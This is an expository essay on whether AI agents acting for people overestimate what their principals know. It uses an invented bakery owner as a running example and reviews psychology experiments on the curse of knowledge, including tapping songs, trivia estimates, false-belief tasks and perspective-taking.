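# The curse of knowledge in AI agents that act for people: how far human errors in judging what others know predict the errors of models

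## What an agent has to know about the person it acts for

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging someone who does not know it. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, and AI agents now face a version of the same problem. An agent here is an AI system built on a language model that carries out tasks for a person, such as answering mail, buying supplies or writing documents, and chooses the steps itself. To do this well, it has to estimate what the person knows and can do, and it usually has far more information about the task than the person does. People who know more than others tend to overestimate what those others know. It is less clear whether agents do too, and whether the research on people helps predict when they will.

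Dana, an invented example, runs a small bakery. She has given an agent access to her email, supplier accounts and files, and asked it to answer her accountant, reorder flour and set up a spreadsheet to track stock. She knows a great deal about dough, ovens and what sells, but she has never learned what depreciation is, and she uses spreadsheets only to type in numbers and add up columns. Services roughly like this are already on sale. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes personal assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities across a subscriber's apps and look for ways to help before the subscriber asks.

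### Four ways to be wrong about Dana

An agent that has its facts right about tax, flour and formulas can still do harm in at least four ways by being wrong about Dana.

An agent can commit the person it acts for to decisions she cannot defend. Dana's accountant writes to ask how she wants to treat the new oven in her accounts. The agent replies in her name that she would rather write off the whole cost this year than spread it over the oven's working life, because orders suggest next year will be weaker. This may be good advice, but the accountant assumes Dana has weighed both options, prepares the accounts accordingly, and rings three months later with a follow-up question. Dana doesn't know what she is supposed to have said. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that agents which send emails and sign up for services create commitments and lead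 third parties to rely on them. With human agents, the law often treats the person represented as knowing the relevant facts that the agent knew (imputation). Lawyers understand this as a way of assigning responsibility, whereas an accountant who receives an email signed "Dana" assumes she actually knows what it says.

An agent can build something that the person it acts for cannot maintain. The stock spreadsheet it builds for Dana is good by an expert's standards, because it looks up current prices in the mill's list and works out when to reorder. Then the mill renames one of its flours, a column fills with error messages, and Dana, who cannot read the formula, goes back to counting sacks. A simpler spreadsheet would have done less but kept working for longer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asks them in its published guidance to consider "background desiderata", standards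 that users hold without stating them, such as staying in the programming language they already use. Being able to repair her own spreadsheet is surely one of these standards for Dana, though she would never think to ask for it.

The agent can also read Dana's past choices as informed when they were not. For three years she has bought the same flour by the sack from the same mill. The agent has read the mill's full price list, on which the same flour costs a fifth less by the pallet, and it concludes that she must have a reason for preferring sacks, perhaps a lack of space. In fact she has an empty storeroom and has never seen the price list. What someone chose is good evidence of what they want only if they knew what else was on offer. *UserHarness* (2026), which presents a method for getting agents to track a user's state of mind, starts from the principle that users act on beliefs rather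 than reality, and that their beliefs change only through evidence they have access to. *BASIS* (2026) criticizes existing tests of agents for often treating the user as a reliable source of information, even though the user's beliefs may be wrong or out of date. Of the four errors, this one is the least likely to be discovered, because the agent takes each reorder as further evidence that she prefers sacks.

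Finally, the agent can fail to tell or ask Dana something because it assumes she already knows it. In an attachment to its latest order confirmation, the mill says that the flour now comes from a plant that also handles soya. The agent reads the attachment and places the usual order without telling Dana, because the notice went to her own inbox and it assumes she has read it. It also does not ask whether she wants to change mills, because it takes her silence for consent. Dana has not opened the email, and the allergen card on her counter is now out of date. Cheong and colleagues summarise a human agent's duty under American law as providing the facts that the agent knows, or has reason to know, the other person would wish to have. An agent that accepts this duty could still breach it by overestimating what Dana has read, because it would then find nothing to pass on.

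### The terms

The *principal* is the person for whom an agent acts, in this case Dana. The term comes from law, where the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other consents. It is doubtful that AI agents fit this definition. Cheong and colleagues argue that they do not, partly because the companies that train, host and adapt a model shape its behaviour alongside the user, which makes it unclear who the principal is. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for everyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, including businesses that build products on the model. Dana's case needs only the narrow sense. Her accountant and the mill are third parties.

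A *user model* is the agent's estimate of what its principal knows, believes and can do. It can be explicit, like a line in the agent's notes that says "Dana is comfortable with spreadsheets", or implicit, as when the agent has no such note but writes formulas that only a comfortable user could follow. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that language models form implicit estimates of their users and that these affect what the models write. In their illustration, changing a model's internal estimate of the user's income from middle to low moved its travel suggestions towards cheaper ones. The estimate may not match the real user. The attributes they describe, such as education and trust in AI, are also too coarse to tell Dana's agent whether Dana can follow a particular formula.

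*Overattribution* means crediting a person with knowledge or skill they lack, as when the agent assumes Dana understands depreciation. *Underattribution* is the opposite error, as when an agent explains to a baker what yeast does or asks her to approve every sack. Both errors cause problems, and Anthropic's guidance reflects the tension between them. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, but checking in more than a simple task requires is a fault.

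The *curse of knowledge* is one possible source of overattribution. The economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber introduced the term in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), and credited Robin Hogarth with suggesting it. They used it for better-informed people's inability to ignore what they know when they predict the judgements of less-informed people, which they measured in an experimental market. Dana's agent would be under the curse if understanding depreciation made it harder for the agent to recognize that she doesn't know what the word means. But the agent could also make this mistake for other reasons. Suppose its notes say "Dana does her own books", meaning that she keeps her receipts in a shoebox. If the agent infers from this that she understands depreciation, its overattribution comes from misinterpreting the note and not from its own knowledge.

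*Projection* means using one's own knowledge or views as evidence about another person's, whether or not this leads to error. For example, the agent may rightly assume that Dana knows, as it does, that bread flour has more protein than cake flour, but wrongly assume that Dana also knows how a lookup formula works. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson argued in *The Projective Way of Knowing* that projection is a generally useful rule of thumb, but that people often apply it uncritically and so assume knowledge that others do not have. It may serve an agent less well than it serves a person. One baker's knowledge is a fair guide to another baker's, but a language model has learned from the writings of specialists in almost every field, so its mixture of knowledge is unlike any person's.

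*Egocentric anchoring* means starting from one's own perspective when estimating another's, and *adjustment* means moving away from that start to allow for differences. *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest account of both. On this account, people start with their own view, jump some distance from it, and check whether the result is a plausible guess at the other person's view. If it isn't, they jump again. They stop at the first plausible guess. Because they approach from their own side, that guess tends to be too close to their own view, which makes the adjustment insufficient. The agent explaining the oven to Dana might do the same. It starts with a sentence that would satisfy an accountant, replaces "depreciate" with "spread the cost", judges that a baker could follow the result, and stops, with "taxable profit"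 and "carrying value" still in the sentence.

*Common ground* is what two parties both know and know that they share. If Dana tells the agent on Monday that Saturday's market is off, the cancellation is common ground. Only the agent has read the soya notice, so the notice is not common ground. Even if Dana had seen it on the mill's website, it would not be common ground, because neither would know that the other had seen it.

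### What a language model knows, and where the knowledge sits

A language model's knowledge comes from its training and its input. Training stores knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge; a plainer name is "trained knowledge". The input consists of the instructions, the conversation so far and any emails, files or search results the agent has opened. For Dana's agent, knowledge of depreciation comes from training, while knowledge of the soya comes from the notice in its input.

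Much of the research on these two sources concerns what happens when they disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a classification with three kinds of conflict: the input contradicts what the model learned, two parts of the input contradict each other, or the learned knowledge is itself inconsistent, so that rewording a question changes the answer. Augenstein reports that models often ignore the input when it contradicts their training. Surprisingly, her group found that doctored text changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often. This is a problem for an agent that buys flour, because prices change often.

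In Dana's case, though, the agent can make a mistake without any conflict. It can be right about depreciation and the soya but wrong about whether she knows about either, and it can make a different kind of mistake about each.

Developers can track and limit the knowledge a model gets from its input. For example, a developer can record which emails Dana has opened and keep the unopened ones from the model while it drafts something in her voice. Zhang (2026) tested something close to this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, using games in which the system records what each character can hear and understand. In most of their replies, models with publicly available weights used information that their character could not have had, even though most of these models stated the character's limits correctly when asked. Five of six proprietary models rarely used such information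 in the main test. Showing a model only what its character had observed prevented the problem. These tests differ from an agent's work, though, because a game character is not a person the model acts for, and nobody relies on what the character says.

No comparable filter exists for knowledge from training. Nobody can hide the meaning of "depreciation" from the model while it writes to the accountant, and no log records whether Dana ever learned the word. The agent has to judge from indirect signs, such as how she phrases her questions and what her old spreadsheets look like. Some cases involve knowledge from both the input and training. In one of Zhang's scenes, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. A character who speaks no Spanish overhears them and later tells a companion about the mirror. The conversation was in the model's input, but the model's ability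 to understand Spanish came from training.

### Same error, same conditions, same reason

Someone who says that AI agents suffer from the curse of knowledge could mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that models, like people, overestimate what others know. For example, the agent expects Dana to follow the lookup formula, but Dana cannot. A researcher can test this claim by comparing the model's estimate of what particular people know with a measurement of what they actually know, regardless of how the model reached its estimate.

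A stronger claim is that models make the error under the same conditions as people. Epley and colleagues found that people's egocentric errors grew under time pressure and shrank when the experimenters paid for accuracy. If models followed the human pattern, one could predict when Dana's agent was likely to misjudge her. But some of the conditions that matter for models seem quite unlike those in the human experiments. For a few of the models Zhang tested, whether a character kept to what it could know depended on incidental details such as the layout of the scene data, which seems unlikely to affect a person's judgment of what someone else knows.

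The most ambitious claim is that models err for the same reason as people. Epley and colleagues meant their sequence of jumps and checks as a literal description of what people do, and they compared it with rival accounts that also predict guesses too close to people's own view. The cause is therefore hard to pin down even in people, and models add further possibilities. A model may have picked up the habit from text written by people with the curse of knowledge. Or its model of the user may be accurate but fail to guide its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied agents navigating simple grid worlds described in text, and found that the models often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it. They note that their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure. Dana's agent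 might similarly say, if asked, that she cannot maintain lookup formulas, and then fill her spreadsheet with them.

The reason for the error matters mainly because the remedy depends on it. If the agent stops too early in adjusting its estimate of what Dana knows, giving it more time or reminding it to think again about her should help. If the estimate is already right but the agent doesn't use it when working on the spreadsheet, more thought about Dana won't help, and the developer has to work on how the agent applies its estimate. Evidence that models make the same error as people therefore justifies a warning, but it isn't enough to justify using psychologists' remedies on models.

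## Experiments on how far people overestimate what others know

To find out whether AI agents overestimate what their principals know in the way people overestimate what others know, we need a figure for people. Experiments by psychologists and economists have produced estimates ranging from almost zero to nearly fifty percentage points. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the experimenters asked people to judge.

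### Tapped songs and ambiguous sentences

The most famous experiment also found the largest overestimate. In *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, a Stanford doctoral dissertation, Newton (1990) divided people into tappers and listeners. Each tapper picked a song from a list of 25 well-known ones and knocked its rhythm on a table, and a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would name about half of the songs, but the listeners named three of 120 (2.5%). The study never appeared in a journal, and most people know it from retellings such as The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, which reprints part of a popular account by Chip and Dan Heath.

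The usual explanation is that a tapper hears the tune in her head while she knocks and cannot easily imagine the knocking without it. This is probably right, but the 47-point gap is a poor measure of how strong the effect is. A rhythm without a melody is nearly useless for identifying a song, so almost any guess would have been too high, and someone with no idea how the listeners would do might well say 50%. The two famous numbers don't include a comparison with people who made the same prediction without knowing the song, which would be needed to show that knowing it caused the error.

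In Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly's *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), speakers read ambiguous sentences aloud and tried to convey one particular meaning. Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* describes 40 pairs of speakers and listeners and 16 sentences. Twelve sentences had an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and four had an ambiguous word, such as "letter" in a sentence about a typist without her glasses. The experimenters warned the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous, but the speakers still overestimated how often listeners understood them. According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, they thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, when the true figure was 61%.

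An average gap of 11 points sounds mild, but the mistakes were lopsided. When a listener had misunderstood, the speaker thought the message had got through 46% of the time. When a listener had understood, the speaker doubted it only 12% of the time. (Schonwlad presents the 46% as the share of apparent successes that were really failures, which doesn't fit the other figures.)

Keysar and Henly also played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people and told them the intended meanings. These overhearers thought the listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the actual rate. A simple version of the curse of knowledge does not easily explain this result, because the overhearers knew what the speakers knew but did not overestimate the listeners' understanding. Keysar thinks the effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how unclear they are.

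Yet knowledge alone did mislead people in an earlier experiment by Keysar and Bridget Bly, which *Illusion of Transparency* describes. They taught one group that the archaic idiom "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and another that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group expected uninformed listeners to infer the meaning it had learned. Perhaps the overhearers did better because they could hear how little the speakers' intonation helped, whereas people who had just learned an idiom had no comparable evidence.

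Keysar's laboratory has since found larger gaps. *Illusions of understanding* summarises an experiment in which Chinese speakers thought that Chinese listeners had understood them 70% of the time, which was 26 points too high. The listeners overestimated by more, thinking they had identified the intended meaning 85% of the time, which was 41 points too high. In a study of hospital interns handing over patients, listed in the University of Chicago's *All research*, the departing and incoming interns disagreed about what mattered most for 60% of the patients but thought the handover had gone well.

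These last two results help explain why people don't learn from experience to expect misunderstanding. A speaker usually finds out about a misunderstanding only if the listener shows it, and a listener who feels sure they understood won't. Dana could reply "fine, thanks" to her agent's explanation of depreciation and wrongly believe she had followed it.

### A market in other people's forecasts

Camerer and colleagues compared people with and without a piece of knowledge who estimated the same thing, a comparison the tapping figures lack. They first gave 51 students at the Wharton business school investment reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added and estimated the first group's average prediction. To do this well,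 they had to ignore the actual earnings they had just seen.

The economists expressed the bias as a weight, *w*:

estimate = *w* × actual earnings + (1 − *w*) × uninformed prediction

As an invented example, suppose the first group predicted earnings of $3.00 per share and the company later earned $4.00. An informed student who estimates the first group's prediction at $3.00 has a *w* of 0 and shows no curse of knowledge. A student who estimates it at $3.40 has a *w* of 0.4, and one who estimates it at $4.00 has a *w* of 1 and treats the outcome as something everybody could have foreseen.

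Most economists would expect this sort of mistake to be costly in a market, so the experimenters set one up. Two groups of nine students who knew the actual earnings traded assets that paid out what the first, uninformed group had predicted. Anyone who let the actual earnings influence what they paid could lose money. Prices nevertheless settled between the uninformed prediction and the actual earnings. For comparison, 32 MBA students in Chicago made the same estimates alone and earned a dollar for each one within 10% of the right answer. After trading, the traders' estimates showed about half as much bias as those of the students working alone. Part of the reason may be that the less biased traders were a little more active, making about 56% of the bids, offers and acceptances.

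The evidence for the halving is weaker than it sounds. The difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies, and it went slightly the other way for two. The traders and the students who worked alone also came from different universities.

Camerer and colleagues concluded that incentives do not reduce the bias, but they paid every participant, so they had no unpaid group for comparison. Their results show only that the bias persists when people are paid, which is compatible with Epley and colleagues' finding that payment makes egocentric errors smaller. The evidence on feedback is somewhat better. Thirteen of the students who worked alone learned the right answer after each company and did no better than the nineteen who didn't, although eight companies gave them little chance to learn.

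The economists put their most valuable result in a footnote. They asked 31 more students, who did not know the actual earnings, to estimate the first group's predictions. These estimates varied around the right answer but were not biased in either direction, so the bias came from knowing the outcome rather than from the task itself.

### Two ways to misjudge what people know

Most of what an agent has to judge about its principal, such as whether Dana knows a word or would recognise a supplier's name, is closer to general knowledge than to an earnings forecast. Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss studied judgments of this kind in *Coordination of Knowledge in Communication* (1992). They asked people to estimate how many others could name particular public figures and everyday objects, and compared the estimates with how many actually could. People were rather good at telling the widely known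 from the obscure, but those who could name an item themselves tended to give higher estimates than those who could not. Lau, Chiu and Hong later modified this design in *I Know What You Know* to get firmer evidence about how such estimates affect the messages people compose.

It is hard to tell from a result like this whether knowledge caused the higher estimates. Someone who can name an opera singer probably has friends who can too, and may sensibly be basing her estimate on them. To isolate the effect of knowledge, an experimenter has to change what the judge knows while keeping the questions the same.

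*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) reports four experiments on how people estimate what others know, all using the same 40 trivia questions. A separate sample of 100 students had already answered the questions without preparation. They got 44% right on average, and the share who answered correctly ranged from 2% to 89% across questions. New participants then estimated, for each question, what percentage of students would know the answer without having studied it.

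Tullis and Feder scored the estimates in two ways. *Calibration* is the mean estimate minus the percentage of people who really know the answer. It measures whether the estimates are right on average, and a positive score means overestimation. *Resolution* is the correlation, across questions, between the estimates and the real percentages. It measures how well a person can tell harder questions from easier ones, and a score of 1 means that the estimates and the real percentages rise and fall together perfectly.

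A judge can have good resolution and poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose 60%, 40% and 20% of people know three facts. A judge who guesses 80%, 60% and 40% has perfect resolution, but each guess is 20 points too high. A judge who guesses 20%, 40% and 60% is exactly right on average but has the order backwards. An agent with the first judge's fault would explain too little to Dana but would at least explain the hardest things first, while one with the second judge's fault would explain yeast and leave out depreciation.

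### What happened as people learned the answers

In the first experiment, 131 students went through the questions three times. On each pass, they tried to answer each question, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how many others would know it. Their own scores rose from 43% to 88%. Their average estimate for other people rose from 53% to 57%, and the overestimate grew from 9 points to 12. Resolution fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

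The students' estimates of other people's knowledge rose, as the curse of knowledge predicts, but only by four points, even though their own knowledge had doubled. Evidently they mostly remembered that the others had not been studying. Some of the 9 points at the start may also come from strict marking, since Tullis and Feder counted misspelled answers as wrong and participants might not have.

To address that worry, the second experiment showed its 131 students the correct answers to only a random half of the questions. In the statistical model that Tullis and Feder fitted to the results, the overestimate for questions whose answers students had seen grew from about 6 points in the first round to nearly 10 in the third. For the other questions, it stayed below one point. The marking was the same for both halves, so it cannot explain the difference. This is among the clearest evidence on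 the subject that learning an answer makes people think more others know it.

Resolution, by contrast, was better for the questions whose answers people had seen. This makes sense because an answer can be a clue to how hard the question is. If the capital turns out to be a city you have never heard of, you can guess that few others knew it. Resolution also declined over the three rounds, but by about the same amount whether or not people saw the answers. Tullis and Feder conclude that studying the facts impaired resolution, but in this experiment repetition seems more likely than knowledge to have caused the decline.

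In the third experiment, 130 students did not have to answer the questions. They saw each one, with or without its answer, and made their estimate. They still learned, scoring 76% on a final test for questions shown with answers and 33% for the rest, but this time the overestimate did not grow significantly from round to round. It was still larger when the answer was on the screen, at roughly 10 to 12 points in the fitted model, compared with 3 or 4 without it. So seeing the answer raised people's estimates from the start, and further learning added little unless people also had to produce the answers themselves.

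The fourth experiment, with 352 students, tested this last point. The students studied some facts once, some twice, some three times and some not at all. Then one group answered each question before estimating how many others would know it, and the other group made all its estimates first. Both groups overestimated more for facts they had studied three times than for facts they had never studied. The difference was around one standard deviation, which psychologists count as large, and was somewhat larger in the group that answered first. Answering first also tied people's estimates more closely to their own performance. Yet the two groups were equally good at telling hard questions from easy ones, with resolutions of 0.48 and 0.47.

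Tullis and Feder conclude, contrary to the usual account of the curse, that people rank questions badly mainly because they lack good evidence about other people, rather than because they lean too heavily on their own knowledge. Before you learn the answers, whether you know one is a decent clue to whether others like you know it. After you learn them, that clue is no longer useful, but if you stop relying on it, you have nothing better to use instead.

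This explanation is plausible, but the fourth experiment is a weaker test of it than it looks. Tullis and Feder found that people who had to answer first gave their own performance a weight of 0.55, and the other group gave it 0.48. The right weight was about 0.35, so a bigger reduction might have improved the estimates. The explanation also covers only resolution. Tullis and Feder say they cannot tell from their data why learning inflates the average estimate, which is the error people usually mean by "the curse of knowledge".

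These experiments may also understate the problem for real experts. The students had learned the answers minutes earlier and knew exactly where they had learned them, whereas an accountant may not remember a time when "depreciation" was an unfamiliar word. Tullis and Feder suggest that their participants would have made more biased estimates if they had had time to forget where their knowledge came from.

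### A smaller effect when the other person's ignorance is obvious

In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom looked for the bias in a setting where it should be easy to avoid. They used a *false-belief task*, which tests whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. Young children find these tasks hard, but adults find the children's versions trivial, so Birch and Bloom gave Yale students a version with a more sensitive measure. In their version, a girl called Vicki leaves her violin in one of several containers and goes out. While she is away, her sister Denise moves it to another container and rearranges the room. The students gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each container.

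Some students learned only that the violin had been moved, and others also learned where. Vicki did not know it had been moved. Students who knew the new location gave a higher probability that Vicki would look there, and a lower probability that she would look where she had left it, than students who did not. This happened only when the new container stood in the violin's old place, which gave students a plausible reason why Vicki might go to it. When the new location was implausible, knowing it made no significant difference.

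The result drew a lot of attention because it seemed to show adults making a weaker form of a mistake children make, but it has not held up well. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven experiments with large samples. They estimated that the true effect was less than half the size Birch and Bloom had reported, and it did not appear reliably across experiments. They also doubted that the plausibility of the location matters enough to affect how people understand each other in real life.

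The violin story describes what Vicki saw and didn't see, whereas participants in the trivia experiments knew only that the others were students and had to infer the rest. If Tullis and Feder are right that people misjudge what others know mostly because they lack evidence about them, the error should shrink when they have that evidence, and in the violin experiments it is small. The violin results therefore shouldn't be treated as a failed replication of the curse of knowledge in general.

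Dana's case has the same contrast. Whether she has opened the mill's email about soya is like the violin question because a log can show the answer, while her understanding of depreciation is more like the trivia questions. A person in the agent's position would probably judge the first better than the second, but that doesn't mean a language model would.

### Experts, laypeople and skills

Nearly all of these experiments concern whether other people know a fact or understand a message. But an agent that builds Dana a spreadsheet has to estimate whether she can use it, and there is much less research on how well people estimate what others can do.

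The main study is Pamela Hinds's *The Curse of Expertise* (1999). She asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would need for a complex task, such as learning to use a mobile phone, and compared their predictions with the actual times. The experts underestimated the novices' times, and the techniques Hinds tried did little to correct their predictions. People with an intermediate amount of experience predicted more accurately. A natural explanation is that intermediate users still remember what confused them, while experts no longer notice most of the steps and so leave them out of their estimates.

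In *Expertise and Estimating What Other People Know* (2001), Rainer Bromme, Riklef Rambow and Matthias Nückles compared experts' and laypeople's estimates of what laypeople know, and found that the laypeople showed the stronger bias. This is evidence against the idea, which Hinds's result may suggest, that the more someone knows, the worse they are at judging what less knowledgeable people know.

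The two results may not conflict. Hinds's experts judged how quickly others could carry out a procedure, while Bromme and colleagues' experts judged what others know. Expertise can also bring evidence about other people. Dana's accountant knows far more about depreciation than Dana does, but she has also watched dozens of shopkeepers go quiet when they hear the word. A layperson who happens to know what it means has never seen this and may assume that everyone knows. If this is right, accuracy depends on how much someone knows about a subject relative to how much they know about the people who don't know it. None of these experiments tested that comparison directly, but it would explain why expertise seems to hurt in one study and help in the other.

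The direction of the error is therefore well established for facts. People who have the answer give higher estimates of how many others know it than people who don't, both with trivia questions and, in a slightly different form, with company earnings. The two strongest designs compared informed with uninformed judges, so neither careless guessing nor a badly chosen task can explain the effect. Its size is less certain. Seeing the answers to trivia questions added between 5 and 10 points, further learning added only a few more, and the effect in the violin story is so small that some experiments don't detect it. Speakers' overestimates were larger in some studies, but speaking may add a separate error.

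None of these figures can be applied to skills. A student's 10-point overestimate of how many others know a capital city doesn't show how far an expert would misjudge Dana's chances of repairing a broken lookup formula. The closest human evidence on that is Hinds's comparison of predicted and actual times, which suggests that the person who built the spreadsheet would be a poor judge of Dana's chances.

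## Experiments on how people correct for what others do not know

The trivia experiments by Tullis and Feder showed that people who know an answer make allowances for people who don't. Psychologists disagree about how people make this correction and why it tends to be too small. If the reason is that people stop thinking too soon, more time and effort should help. If the reason is that they lack evidence about the other person, thinking for longer won't help much, and asking the person would work better.

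### Starting from oneself

Nickerson described the process in three stages in *How We Know—and Sometimes Misjudge—What Others Know* (1999). Suppose Dana's accountant is writing to her about the new oven. The accountant starts with her own knowledge and removes whatever she recognises as unusual, such as tax law, to get a default picture of what a random person knows. She then adapts this into an initial picture of Dana, who runs a bakery, so she understands ovens, and sends invoices, so she presumably knows what an invoice is. Finally, the accountant revises the picture as they talk. If Dana asks what "write off" means, the accountant explains it and is more careful with the next term.

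Mistakes can happen at any stage, but those made in the first are probably the hardest to notice. The accountant can only remove knowledge that she recognises as unusual. If "gross" and "net" feel like ordinary English to her, she will assume that a random person understands them, and then that Dana does, until Dana says something that shows she is confused.

Nickerson's stages describe what people work from, but not how far they move from their own view. Epley and colleagues proposed that people stop adjusting at the first value that seems plausible.

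### Five experiments on stopping too soon

Epley and colleagues first had 70 Chicago undergraduates read twelve stories about a man called Tom. In one, Tom goes to see a comedian on a friend's recommendation and either loves the show or hates it. The students then heard a recording, in a flat voice, of Tom's message urging another friend to see the comedian "to believe how hilarious he really is". Some students judged whether Tom was being sarcastic, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). Others predicted whether the friend who received the message, and did not know how Tom's evening had gone, would think he was being sarcastic.

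Students who judged Tom's meaning gave average scores of 0.61 after bad events and −0.52 after good ones, a gap of 1.13. Students who predicted the friend's interpretation gave 0.34 and −0.27, a gap of 0.61. The friend hears the same message in both cases, so this second gap should have been zero. The students who made predictions had corrected for a little under half of the effect of their inside knowledge.

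Almost any theory of the bias would predict a partial correction, so the other experiments tried to interfere with how people make that correction. In the second, 96 students made yes-or-no predictions about the same messages. The experimenters told half of them to take their time and gave the others three seconds. The hurried students expected listeners to hear sarcasm in 66% of the messages that followed bad events and 28% of those that followed good ones. The unhurried students expected it in 50% and 45%, a difference too small to count as a bias. Hurried students also took longer to predict that a listener would disagree with them (1,013 milliseconds) than to predict agreement (820). This fits the idea that people need time to move away from their own view, though people may simply be slower whenever two pieces of information conflict.

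In the third experiment, 61 students outside a university dining hall in Vancouver tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without that information. In an earlier test, 50% of uninformed tasters had identified the drinks correctly, the rate expected from guessing. Students with no incentive estimated 64.8%, while those who could win a $50 voucher for the best estimate said 54.4%. Epley and colleagues take this to mean that the voucher made students adjust further. But a cautious person with no idea would also write 50%, so the voucher may have made students more cautious without making them think harder about uninformed tasters.

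In the fourth experiment, 53 Cornell students listened to part of a Queen song played backwards. The experimenters told some of them to listen for a phrase about smoking marijuana, and 88% of these students heard it, while none of the others did. All the students then estimated how many of their peers would hear the phrase without a hint, while either nodding or shaking their heads. Earlier research suggested that nodding makes people more willing to accept an idea. Informed students estimated 55% when nodding and 44% when shaking their heads, while uninformed students estimated 16% when nodding and 28% when shaking their heads.

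Epley and colleagues had predicted this reversal. They expected informed students to start by assuming that everyone would hear it and adjust down, uninformed students to start by assuming that nobody would and adjust up, and nodding to make both groups stop adjusting early. But the evidence is weak. Each group had only about 13 students, neither difference was statistically significant by itself, and the combined pattern was only just significant.

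The last experiment tested the stopping rule directly. Seventy-eight Harvard students read ten of Tom's messages as emails. Half estimated what percentage of uninformed readers would think each message sincere, and the other half gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. Some students in each half had to answer within three seconds.

| What the students knew | Time allowed | Average estimate | Average plausible range |
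|---|---|---|---|
| Bad event | No limit | 61% | 59–73% |
| Good event | No limit | 78% | 64–78% |
| Bad event | 3 seconds | 44% | 59–73% |
| Good event | 3 seconds | 83% | 65–78% |

Without a time limit, the students' estimates were at the edge of the plausible range closest to their own reading of the message. Epley and colleagues argue that this rules out the idea that people take a weighted average of their own view and the other person's, because averaging would shift the whole range and leave the estimate near its middle.

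The results from the hurried students show a weakness in this argument. Those students' estimates fell outside the range that other hurried students considered plausible. Time pressure changed the estimates but barely changed the ranges, and Epley and colleagues conclude that people produce ranges by a different mental process. They may well be right, but if so, a weighted average could produce the estimates without affecting the ranges, and where an estimate falls within the range is then only weak evidence of how people made it.

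Some more direct evidence suggests that people adjust their estimates in steps. Epley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students put on a T-shirt showing an embarrassing celebrity and estimated how many people in the room would recognise the face. 73% of the students said they had considered another number first, and 72% of those said that number was higher than their final answer.

Across the five experiments, the bias disappeared only when the experimenters told students to take their time or offered them a prize. Other attempts to make people try harder have failed. Tullis and Feder cite studies in which people remained biased after being explicitly warned about the curse of knowledge, after being told to focus on the other person's perspective, and, in accounting decisions, when offered rewards for ignoring what they knew. *Lifting the curse of knowing*, a later experiment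 with sarcastic messages, found that feedback on people's judgements improved their perspective-taking. Feedback gives people evidence about others as well as a reason to try harder, so this result does not particularly support the stopping rule.

Epley and colleagues also limit their account to cases where people's own view seems a sensible place to start when judging what someone else thinks. A logger who wants to know what an environmentalist thinks may start from a stereotype of environmentalists instead, and people in such disputes tend to exaggerate how different the other side is.

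### Objects that the speaker cannot see

All of these experiments asked people to make a judgement about someone else. *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000) instead tested how people follow someone's instructions. Each of the twenty participants sat in front of a stand with sixteen slots and moved objects as a "director" on the other side told them to. Some slots had closed backs, so the director could not see what was in them. In one round, the participant could see three candles, the smallest of which was hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", he could only have meant the smaller of the two he could see.

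An eye tracker recorded that participants looked at the hidden object, on average, about 0.6 seconds before the one the director meant. They also took an average of 1.4 seconds longer to settle on the right object than in comparison rounds, where the closed slot held something irrelevant such as a toy monkey. A few very slow responses inflate this average, and the difference between medians was 0.7 seconds. Participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of the rounds and moved it in 17%, but they never reached for the irrelevant object in the comparison rounds.

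Perhaps some participants had lost track of what the director could see. In a second experiment, 40 new participants put the objects into the closed slots themselves, and still reached for the hidden object 20% of the time. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) had participants hide an object in a bag before the game. Participants often took the director to mean that object, although they knew he had no idea what it was. Adults evidently can distinguish what they know from what someone else knows and still fail to use the distinction when they act.

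The eye movements seem to show anchoring and adjustment, with people starting from an egocentric answer and then correcting it. But in the five seconds before the key instruction, participants in the second experiment looked more at the objects that both people could see, so they were already taking some account of the director's view. Keysar and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show whether people at first ignore the director's view or use it to treat the objects hidden from the director as somewhat less likely candidates.

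Critics have also questioned whether the participants were making mistakes at all. The director worked with the experimenters and followed a script. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* compares scripted with unscripted speakers and argues that the script made the director uncooperative, because his key instructions gave less information than a listener could reasonably expect. A speaker who knows that the listener can see more will often add a detail, such as the candle's colour. A listener who relies on speakers to do this saves effort and will usually be right.

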